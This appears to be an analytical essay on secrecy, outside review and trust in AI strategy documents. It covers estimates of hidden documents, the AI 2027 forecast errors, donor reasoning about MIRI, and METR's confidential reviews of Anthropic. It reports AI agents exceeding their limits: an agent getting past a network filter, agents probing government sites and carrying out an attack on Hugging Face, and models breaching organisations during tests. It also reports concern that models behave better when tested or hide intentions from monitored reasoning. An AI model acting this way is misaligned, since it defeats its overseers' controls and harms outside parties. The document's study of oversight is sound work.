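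In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. News agencies explained it differently. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India) followed OpenAI's report and traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press) instead connected it with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both may have contributed, but readers can't tell from a list of incidents which one decided the matter, or what would have happened without it.

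The public learned of OpenAI's next decision from the Wall Street Journal, which reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the Reuters summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A newspaper story about failed tests can't supply everything an outsider would use to judge whether OpenAI was right. The outsider would need to know how often the model exceeded its scope and how serious this was. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had considered releasing the model to a few customers, and how much it expected rivals to gain from the delay.

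The difference may be because the earlier incidents had affected other people. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it. Anthropic was in a similar position when it disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations. At the end of August it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra took place inside OpenAI, and nobody outside had an incident to ask about. These few cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that companies explain themselves most fully when outsiders already know something went wrong.

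The published reports also mostly cover safety engineering, meaning what failed and how to prevent it. They include less about strategy, such as how a company weighed the danger of continuing against the disadvantage of falling behind. Even a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack doesn't show why a two-week pause was long enough.

### Estimating a hidden total

Biologists count the fish in a lake with a standard method for estimating a total from two incomplete samples. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

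Two of the routes by which private documents come out could serve as the two catches. Suppose that lawsuits have brought out 20 strategy documents from AI companies, that leaks have brought out 15, and that three came out both ways. (All these figures are invented.) A fifth of the leaked documents had also come out in court. If courts bring out about a fifth of everything, and they have brought out 20 documents, there should be about 100 in total. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the numbers are small, so statisticians often add one to each of the three figures and subtract one at the end:

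(21 × 16 / 4) − 1 = 83

The two lists contain 32 different documents between them (20 + 15 − 3), so about 51 would still be hidden.

A small change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. With two documents on both lists it would be 111, and with four it would be about 66. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 29. Two standard errors either way would put the total between about 25 and 141, but the lower figure is impossible because 32 documents are already public. Even if all its assumptions held, the method would therefore only place the total between 32 and roughly 140.

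One of those assumptions, that the routes are independent, is almost certainly false. Lawyers and journalists both seek out documents about scandals and ignore careful memos on export controls, so a document that came out in court is also more likely to leak. The next table shows how the same invented figures could arise from a much larger total.

| Kind of document | True number | Out in court | Leaked | Expected on both lists |
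|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsworthy | 64 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Dull | 200 | 4 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Total | 264 | 20 | 15 | About 3 |

A quarter of the newsworthy documents come out in court, including three of the 12 that leak, and those three account for nearly all the overlap. Someone who saw only the totals would estimate 83 documents when the true number was 264. That estimate is fairly close to the number of newsworthy documents but misses most of the dull ones, which may include the best reasoning.

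Lawyers who read about a leaked memo in the newspaper can also ask for it by name, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further. But journalists have little reason to publish a document already in the court record, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. For company documents, the shared interest in scandal is probably the stronger effect, so an estimate of 83 would more likely be too low than too high. It would also leave out reasoning nobody wrote down and documents the company had deleted.

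The two samples have to come from the same population. Court exhibits from OpenAI can't sensibly be combined with documents that research groups such as MIRI released voluntarily, because hardly any document could appear on both lists. With no overlap, the formula gives (21 × 16 / 1) − 1 = 335, but this number would be large only because the samples came from different populations.

Nobody seems to have compiled the necessary lists. A researcher would have to choose a company and a period, then decide what counts as a strategy document and when two drafts count as one. The work would be tedious but feasible if the company were OpenAI, whose documents have come out in court and through leaks.

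### How much of the secrecy hazard explains

No full count is possible yet, but at least three important judgements rested on reasoning that outsiders could not read in full at the time. In 2017 MIRI concluded that no AI project was adequate, and OpenAI's leaders debated whether to remain a nonprofit. In 2026 OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The true number is surely far higher, since these cases came to light through a MIRI employee's persistence, a billionaire's lawsuit and a newspaper's sources.

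The known cases also give a rough idea of why people keep such material private.

| Private material | How the public learned of it | Most likely reason for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's drafts | He published them | Unfinished |
| "Six Dimensions" | MIRI published it | Unfinished |
| Brockman's journal | Lawsuit | Personal privacy |
| Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document | He described it after OpenAI fired him | Employer's rules on confidentiality |
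| Memo by Anthropic's chief executive | Leak | Reputation |
| Memo by OpenAI's revenue chief | Leak | Commerce |
| Test results for GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report | Unclear; perhaps commerce, reputation and hazard together |

Danger to the public is a plausible reason for secrecy in only one of the seven cases, where details of how the model exceeded its limits might help somebody misuse it. Hazard could still explain more than a seventh of all secrecy, because the most dangerous documents are the least likely to become public. If 20 of 100 private documents were hazardous, and 2% of those eventually became public compared with 10% of the rest, we would expect 0.4 hazardous documents and eight others to come out. Only about 5% of the released documents would be hazardous, compared with 20% of the original 100. Seven cases are also a very small sample. If a fifth of all private documents were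 hazardous, even a random sample of seven would contain none about 21% of the time.

MIRI and Conjecture wrote their policies mainly for technical research, so the policies provide little evidence that strategy papers are often hazardous.

Most of the secrecy around AI strategy is therefore probably due to commercial interests and convenience. Commercial interests matter more at the companies, where employees' contracts protect whatever the firm considers valuable. Convenience seems to matter more at research groups. Drexler and MIRI, for example, both left drafts unpublished because they still needed a final revision. Probably a minority of documents are withheld because publishing them could be dangerous, though these may include some of the most important ones. An organisation could replace this guess with a figure for its own work by recording why it restricts each document and publishing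 the totals once a year.

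## What is lost without outside readers, and how far to trust unseen reasoning

When authors keep a strategy document private, they lose the chance for outside readers to find mistakes in it, and the size of that loss depends on how many those readers would have found. Outsiders, meanwhile, have to decide how much to trust a conclusion without seeing the argument for it.

### How often readers miss a flaw

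Suppose a memo contains one serious flaw, and each reader independently has a 10% chance of spotting it. The probability that all N readers miss it is 0.9^N, which is 73% for three readers and 0.5% for fifty.

Readers who share an office or a set of beliefs are not independent. Say there is a 30% chance that the flaw is in a blind spot they all share, such as an assumption that nobody in the office questions. In that case none of them finds it, however many there are. Otherwise each has a 0.1 chance as before. The probability that they all miss it becomes:

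0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9^N

This gives 81% for three readers and 30% for fifty. The blind spot lowers each reader's overall chance of finding the flaw from 10% to 7% and also makes the readers fail together. To separate the two effects, the last column of the table shows readers who each have a 7% chance but fail independently.

| Readers | All miss it (10% each, independent) | All miss it (30% chance of a shared blind spot) | All miss it (7% each, independent) |
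|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 81% | 80% |
| 10 | 35% | 54% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% | 3% |

Failing together makes almost no difference with three readers but accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk with fifty. A team with only three readers therefore mainly needs more of them. Three more colleagues would reduce the risk from 81% to 67%, and three outsiders with a separate blind spot would reduce it to 66%. But if 25 colleagues have already read the memo, another 25 would only reduce the risk from 35% to 30%, while 25 such outsiders would reduce it to 12%.

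Fewer readers are needed if they are more competent. A specialist with a 0.5 chance of spotting the flaw is about as likely to find it as six or seven of these ordinary readers combined. Someone who reads only the summary has almost no chance of finding a mistake in an appendix, so N should count only the people who check the part that contains the flaw.

### The errors in the AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their coauthors also published appendices and computer code to explain their dates. One appendix forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can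 do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the forecasters' two methods extended the trend METR had measured in AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate, here 80%. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave a weight of 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

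In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One of its main objections was that this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The starting horizon does not appear in this sum. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date for the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, even though the result depends heavily on it.

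titotal also objected to the equation for how much AI tools speed up AI research. Applied to past years, it implied that research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had himself estimated a speed-up of 3–30%. The resulting curves also fitted the historical data poorly. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew two other curves that fitted it about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

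The remaining complaints were about presentation. The authors had circulated a graph of AI 2027's prediction that the model had not produced, and the caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling got easier, though the model used 10%. For their second method, they described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but their code used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead of the fit. titotal at first accused them of leaving these estimates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised.

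### What the authors changed

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits "a few outright errors". The problem with the research speed-up was a bug, and fixing it alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The authors had also accepted corrections from Peter Johnson, who found problems before titotal did but never wrote a long post about them. These corrections and a few smaller improvements by the authors moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under their advertised bounty scheme for critics.

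They kept the disputed curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. They mainly argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon is measured relative to what humans can do. If such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than an exponential. They also replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling time to match, since the horizon would take longer to double for less capable systems. This is reasonable, but it means the settings suit only one starting point. Lifland had already conceded to Johnson in a forum discussion that the model gave unreasonable results when the horizon started very low.

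Other readers then checked titotal's critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed its substance but found that it demanded too close a match with past data in several places.

The authors' personal forecasts changed too. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median date for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections, and to 2035 by January 2026. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to the end of 2030. Outside criticism explains only part of this change, since the group had also seen several more months of evidence and replaced its model. The new one, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before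 then. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that titotal "did make some good points" but had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

It is not yet clear whether the later dates are more accurate. In 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, where a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. At that pace, a superhuman coder would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028, closer to the simpler model's original median than to the corrected one. This calculation is rough because the scenario itself expects progress to accelerate. Still, a critic can correct a mistake without making the conclusion more accurate, because another mistake may have been offsetting it.

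### Who found the errors

AI 2027 had hundreds of reviewers, according to its authors, although some saw only parts of it. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks of publication. The authors paid only two people for finding mistakes in the timelines model. Most of the other readers had probably never opened the code, so the number who could have found the bug was far smaller than the audience.

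Even people who opened the code could miss problems. *The practical value of flawed models* includes a first-hand account from a reader who had explored the simulation, found the steep curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero. This reader still did not notice how strange the curve was, and missed several other problems that titotal later described.

If the AI Futures Project had circulated only a summary, a reader could have questioned the curve but could not have discovered that the code ignored the RE-Bench fit. A mistake of this size would matter in a private memo. If the frontier memo's 12-month estimate for the rival is nine months too short, the company has a lead of 15 months instead of six and much less reason to hurry.

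### Open work that nobody checks

Even when a document is published, competent people may not read it. In the comments on a 2019 review of AI safety charities, a MIRI supporter argued that outsiders had hardly checked its work more when it was open. The commenter said that most academics and companies had shown no interest. A few capable outsiders did engage, including Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, but the commenter remembered them mostly saying that they didn't see why the research would work, and doubted they would ever have proved that it couldn't.

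This fits with Soares's complaint that most readers misunderstood MIRI's papers. The commenter had also found them confusing, and felt they understood the purpose of the technical research only after MIRI published a more accessible series of posts about it in 2018.

Someone objected that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI's work and donated a substantial sum because it liked a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The commenter agreed, and recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought MIRI's work "pretty terrible" before that paper. A published result had therefore changed an important funder's mind, which secret work can do only if the funder is allowed to see it.

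The commenter's main point is plausible, but it doesn't show that MIRI lost nothing by closing its research. If three competent readers each independently have a 10% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them will find it. Secrecy reduces that chance to zero unless they get access, and the commenter regretted that these few people could no longer engage with the current research. An outsider's remark that they can't see why a plan would work is also useful, even without proof that the plan will fail, because the authors may have left out a step.

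Publishing lets people the author would never have chosen check the work, read one another's objections and see whether the author answers them. But an author can't make a competent stranger spend weeks on it. AI 2027 was unusual in attracting such a critic. Its critic titotal reports having planned to ignore it and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading. Its authors also made criticism easier by releasing their code, offering money to people who found mistakes and replying to critics. A little-known strategy paper might get less scrutiny than a private memo that three specialists have agreed to read.

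### Trust in documents that few people have seen

Outsiders who can't see the reasoning behind a conclusion, and so can't check it, may still defer, accepting the conclusion because of who holds it. In a 2020 forum exchange, two people discussed how much members of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, deferred in this way. One had heard a fair number of comments suggesting that they did, mostly about very large documents on AI safety and strategy that supposedly existed inside OpenAI and MIRI.

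The other participant had heard people say that an idea might be in a secret Google document, but doubted that those people trusted the process that produced such documents. This participant agreed that people accepted many of MIRI's conclusions because they assumed its internal reasoning was good. The participant thought this was bad, but had seen nothing similar with OpenAI. Neither participant claimed to have read the documents.

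The first participant thought some deference was reasonable, and would give a person's view on AI timelines a bit more weight after hearing that they had thought about it enough to write 200 pages. But people outside the movement, with no independent reason to trust the author, would give the document less weight, and the participant thought they would "largely be correct in doing so". The main drawback of private documents might therefore be that the movement could not convince sceptical outsiders.

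Both reactions can be reasonable, because a friend of the author may have seen years of the author's other work, while a stranger has only heard that a document exists. The document's length shows that the author made an effort, which is some evidence that they considered objections. But length can also make weaknesses harder to see. By titotal's count, the second AI 2027 model had about 14 parameters, and METR's trend had only 11 data points. One reader of the dispute said that the intuitions of forecasters with a good record were worth something, but were a completely different kind of evidence from a simple trend extrapolation. Readers could work out which kind they were getting because the model was public, but they would have to guess if the document were hidden.

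They would also need to know when the author wrote it. In 2021, Lifland's median date for AGI was 2060, but in April 2025 it was 2031. Someone who deferred to a private document he wrote in 2021 might have kept believing its conclusion long after Lifland had abandoned it.

Insiders deserve more deference on some questions than on others. A reader might provisionally accept the frontier company's measurements of its own models but give little weight to its unseen argument about the rival, because the company has no special knowledge of that subject and has an interest in the answer.

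### The donor's dilemma

Donors often have to act on such judgements. In December 2018, the month after MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, a reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for potential donors tried to decide how to account for the policy. The reviewer normally compared an organisation's output that year with its budget. MIRI had published little in 2018 beyond a few pieces, and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019.

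The reviewer did not want donors to push researchers into publishing something dangerous. But if donors fund anyone who says their work is important and has to be secret, charlatans can take advantage of them. If donors refuse, they give researchers a financial incentive to reveal hazards. Donors can't tell from a group's silence whether its secrecy is justified. As the reviewer pointed out, a group may also be silent because it has failed to produce anything publishable, because its members enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or because it is doing something bad.

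The reviewer considered three ways donors could deal with secret work. They could fund it only when it was done by people of exceptional integrity whose moral code they understood, but the reviewer did not think that MIRI or many other organisations met this standard. Large donors could read the work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but the reviewer had seen no sign that MIRI was arranging this. Finally, donors could hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking hazardous information.

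The dilemma arises only when the work is dangerous, because a donor who insists on reading a draft that is merely unfinished puts nobody at risk. When a result is dangerous, a nonprofit that is running out of money could easily persuade itself that the result is safe to release.

A researcher funded by MIRI suggested that donors could judge a partly secret organisation by its public output. They would treat the secret work like a charity's administrative costs, which are acceptable if the visible results justify the whole budget. This protects donors from charlatans, but an organisation that does valuable work entirely in secret would get no funding.

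### What silence is worth as evidence

The commenter who defended MIRI in 2019 argued that its silence need not mean failure, because MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose logical induction, a real result. This shows that a successful group may stay silent. To learn anything from the silence, a donor also has to ask how often an unsuccessful group would stay silent.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that an organisation's hidden work is strong. The organisation would stay silent 90% of the time if the work were strong and 80% of the time if it were weak. After observing silence, the donor should put the chance that the work is strong at:

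(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

The silence has changed the estimate by only three percentage points because the ratio of 90% to 80% is close to one.

Now suppose that a competent reviewer reads the hidden work. This reviewer endorses 80% of strong work and 20% of weak work, so an endorsement is four times as likely if the work is strong. It moves the donor from 30% to:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

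The next table compares these with other evidence, using invented figures and starting from 30% each time.

| What the donor learns | Chance if the work is strong | Chance if the work is weak | Donor's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation is silent | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| The organisation says the work is going well | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| The organisation admits slow progress | 20% | 40% | 18% |
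| The reviewer endorses the work | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| The reviewer declines to endorse it | 20% | 80% | 10% |

The rows about the organisation's own reports are the most debatable. The charity reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's admission of slow progress in 2019, because organisations differ so much in how optimistically they describe themselves. The commenter replied that a somewhat negative report was at least not an obvious attempt to sell something, and that MIRI's annual reports were among the few signs of how its research was going. In the table, an admission of slow progress changes the estimate more than good news does, which supports the commenter. But if groups differed more in how modestly they describe themselves than in how strong they are, a donor would learn little from either kind of report.

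The donor's starting estimate also matters. Someone who knows the researchers might start at 70%. Silence would raise that estimate to 72%, and the reviewer's endorsement would raise it to 90%. So two donors who disagreed before the silence will still disagree after it, though both may be reasoning correctly. Insiders and outsiders differed over the 200-page document in much the same way.

Several endorsements may be worth no more than one. If a second reviewer independently judges the work and endorses it, the donor who started at 30% should move to 87%. If the second reviewer defers to the first, the estimate should stay at 63%, even if 20 more people do the same. A donor therefore needs to know who read the work and who relied on somebody else's opinion. Small donors lacked this information about the committee behind Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI. If its members had relied on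 MIRI's reputation, a donor who already knew that reputation would have learned very little from their support.

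## Confidential review by chosen outsiders

In a confidential review, an author who can't safely publish a document shows it to a few chosen outsiders, who publish a verdict on whether it holds up but not the document itself. A donor who reads the verdict learns something about the work, while only a few more people learn the secret. How much the donor learns depends on the terms of the review, and the organisation under review usually has a large say in setting them.

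### Six choices

Whoever sets up a confidential review has to settle six things, and a bad choice on any one of them can make the review worthless:

1. Who picks the readers. An author can pick friends who share every assumption in the document, or critics who know so little about the subject that nobody will listen to them.
2. What the readers may see. Readers who get only a summary can check whether the conclusion follows from it, but not whether the summary is accurate.
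3. Who pays. A reviewer who needs the author's money next year has a reason to be gentle this year.
4. Who may edit the verdict. An author who can block publication can bury any verdict that hurts.
5. Whether dissent comes out. If three readers have to sign a joint statement, the most worried of them may have to drop the objection that mattered.
6. Whether the public learns what the author withheld. "We found no serious problems" means little from someone who saw half the files, and outsiders can't tell unless the reviewer is free to tell them.

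A secret veto does more damage than it might seem to. Take the donor who gave hidden work a 30% chance of being strong and moved to 63% after a reviewer endorsed it. That reviewer endorses 80% of strong work and 20% of weak work. Now suppose the organisation can quietly ask three such reviewers, each judging independently, and publish only a favourable verdict. Strong work will get at least one endorsement 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³), but weak work will get one 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A donor who knows about the arrangement and sees an endorsement should move only to:

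(0.3 × 0.992) / (0.3 × 0.992 + 0.7 × 0.488) ≈ 0.47

With ten reviewers the figure is 32%, so the endorsement is almost worthless. The organisation can fix much of this by announcing every review before it starts, so that people notice if a verdict never appears.

### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

In 2016, two years before MIRI made most of its research private, Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI and found the work unusually hard to judge. It asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI chose five. Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers. Two of its four technical advisers, who included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, read each of the first four results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed those four. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety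 work, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. It had the fewest reviewers of the results, although MIRI thought it was more impressive than its older work.

Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarised its advisers' view by comparing the total output to roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It published the outside reviews of the three finished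 papers without the reviewers' names, along with those by three of the four advisers, so donors could compare its summary with the reviews themselves.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its work had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss it. If so, a donor learns very little from a bad review, for the same reason that they learn little from silence. However, an organisation with weak results could make the same prediction. Dewey had some evidence against MIRI's explanation. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, he noted that the reviewers had mostly described the papers' aims accurately and that some had praised one paper as novel and impressive. He would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews from people who had simply failed to understand MIRI. But someone at MIRI later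 admitted answering Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process, so there was probably some misunderstanding.

Dewey put the chance that this research would be very helpful at around 10%. He told readers that his colleagues and MIRI's staff disagreed with parts of his write-up, and that some of it was very likely mistaken, though he didn't know which parts. He published it instead of continuing to revise it in private because private comments gave people outside a small circle little chance to correct him. A confidential reviewer may be wrong too, which is a good reason to publish the reasoning as well as the grade.

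The next year, Open Philanthropy (2017) changed its mind about the money and recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. It also worried less that a big grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the field. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. Logical induction had been too confidential to show to outside academics in 2016, but it was the result that helped MIRI most once a wider group could read it.

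In the review, Open Philanthropy also asked whether this kind of research would make AI safer at all. It left that strategic question mainly to its advisers and used the eight academics to judge progress. After MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy, Open Philanthropy made its 2019 grant through a committee. It again referred readers to the pros and cons in its past write-ups, although those covered work that anyone could read by then.

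### METR and Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic invited METR to review a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams and some unpublished test data. METR also wrote a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

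In one of its answers, Anthropic said that its training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model could learn to keep bad intentions out of the text that people monitor. METR followed up by asking for details, which someone who had read only the finished report would have had no reason to do. Anthropic then looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

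METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic was overconfident in places. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others. METR disclosed that it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and that it had interviewed only one employee who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, though it had hoped to interview several. It could not publish those answers. Anthropic read the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and asked for no changes.

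METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerned the model Claude Opus 4.6 and was done on worse terms. Anthropic again supplied the full text and answered more than two dozen questions, but it also had a general right to veto publication. By the strict definition of outside review, reviewers who need permission to publish are not free to report what they find. The damage was limited because Anthropic let METR say publicly from the start that it was doing the review, so a veto would have been conspicuous. It was also limited because METR disclosed the one change that resulted from Anthropic's check, a rewording that revealed less about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's.

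METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that it suspected the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested, and that it thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original. If it had published only the later review, readers would have seen milder criticism of an improved report, and could not have known how much had changed.

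METR resolved or downgraded a few of its objections because of information that Anthropic sent privately and did not put in the report. This information didn't always help Anthropic. For example, the company told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill at secretly completing suspicious tasks. This reassured METR slightly about the model but made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. Everyone else has to trust METR's account of all this, which is a limitation of confidential review even when it works well.

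### The survey of 16 employees

The most useful disagreement came that spring, over whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research. Anthropic's main evidence that it couldn't was a survey in which 16 of its staff judged whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

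Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also worried that employees might feel pressured to give reassuring answers in a direct conversation, though the summaries it saw gave it no reason to think this had happened.

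METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR was persuaded by its own testing and by the fact that the public had been using the model for months without credible reports of such automation.

A model already in use builds up a record that can make up for a weak argument, but executives making most strategic decisions, such as whether to race, won't have such a record to consult. METR's reviews also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which was already public. The second review took about seven weeks from the first documents to the final drafts, a long time for a company that expects a six-month lead.

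METR got better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company about the risk that AI agents inside the company might cause harm on purpose. According to METR (2026), the companies could approve which nonpublic evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. A one-sentence statement like this does a company no commercial harm, and readers learn from it most of what they need to know about what was left out.

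### Reviewing an incident

METR and Redwood's August reports on the Hugging Face attack differed from other reviews because they concerned an event. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that METR went on to investigate the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. For such cases, METR proposes reading transcripts of the AI agents' actions, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

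Outsiders can more easily keep a company honest about an incident than about a plan. Hugging Face had its own knowledge of the attack, and OpenAI published a technical report, so readers could compare several accounts. The only account of a decision to pause for two weeks instead of six may be in the minds of a few executives. An investigator could interview them, but only if the inquiry covered the decision as well as the attack.

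### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and give them roughly the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have taken different approaches.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, and Accenture fails that test. Its staff may be scrupulous, but a critical finding could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

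The arrangement with METR, announced in mid-October, is much stronger. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and the same level of access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up the veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

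METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information than METR but can publish without permission. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A headline about "independent evaluators at Anthropic" could therefore refer to any of these three arrangements.

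On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give them access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they don't get the employee-level access Altman promised. He's right about that gap, because evaluators who have to request files for a defined purpose will seldom come across files that nobody has told them about.

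Under Apollo's published terms, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

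The rule about employees matters because of what happened in October, when OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, if employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will tell the evaluator less, whatever the contract allows.

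The White House accord that six companies signed in September has weaker terms than either arrangement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and because there are no uniform rules for evaluators, the company has most of the bargaining power. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of meeting the accord.

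Illinois's SB 315 differs from voluntary review because it provides for annual audits under a legal mandate. An auditor would not need an invitation, and a company could not end the arrangement after an embarrassing year. However, an annual audit could still come too late for a decision that executives make in a week.

A voluntary practice can also lapse without anyone breaking a promise. Anthropic's current safety policy, as quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" public external review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report, but Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

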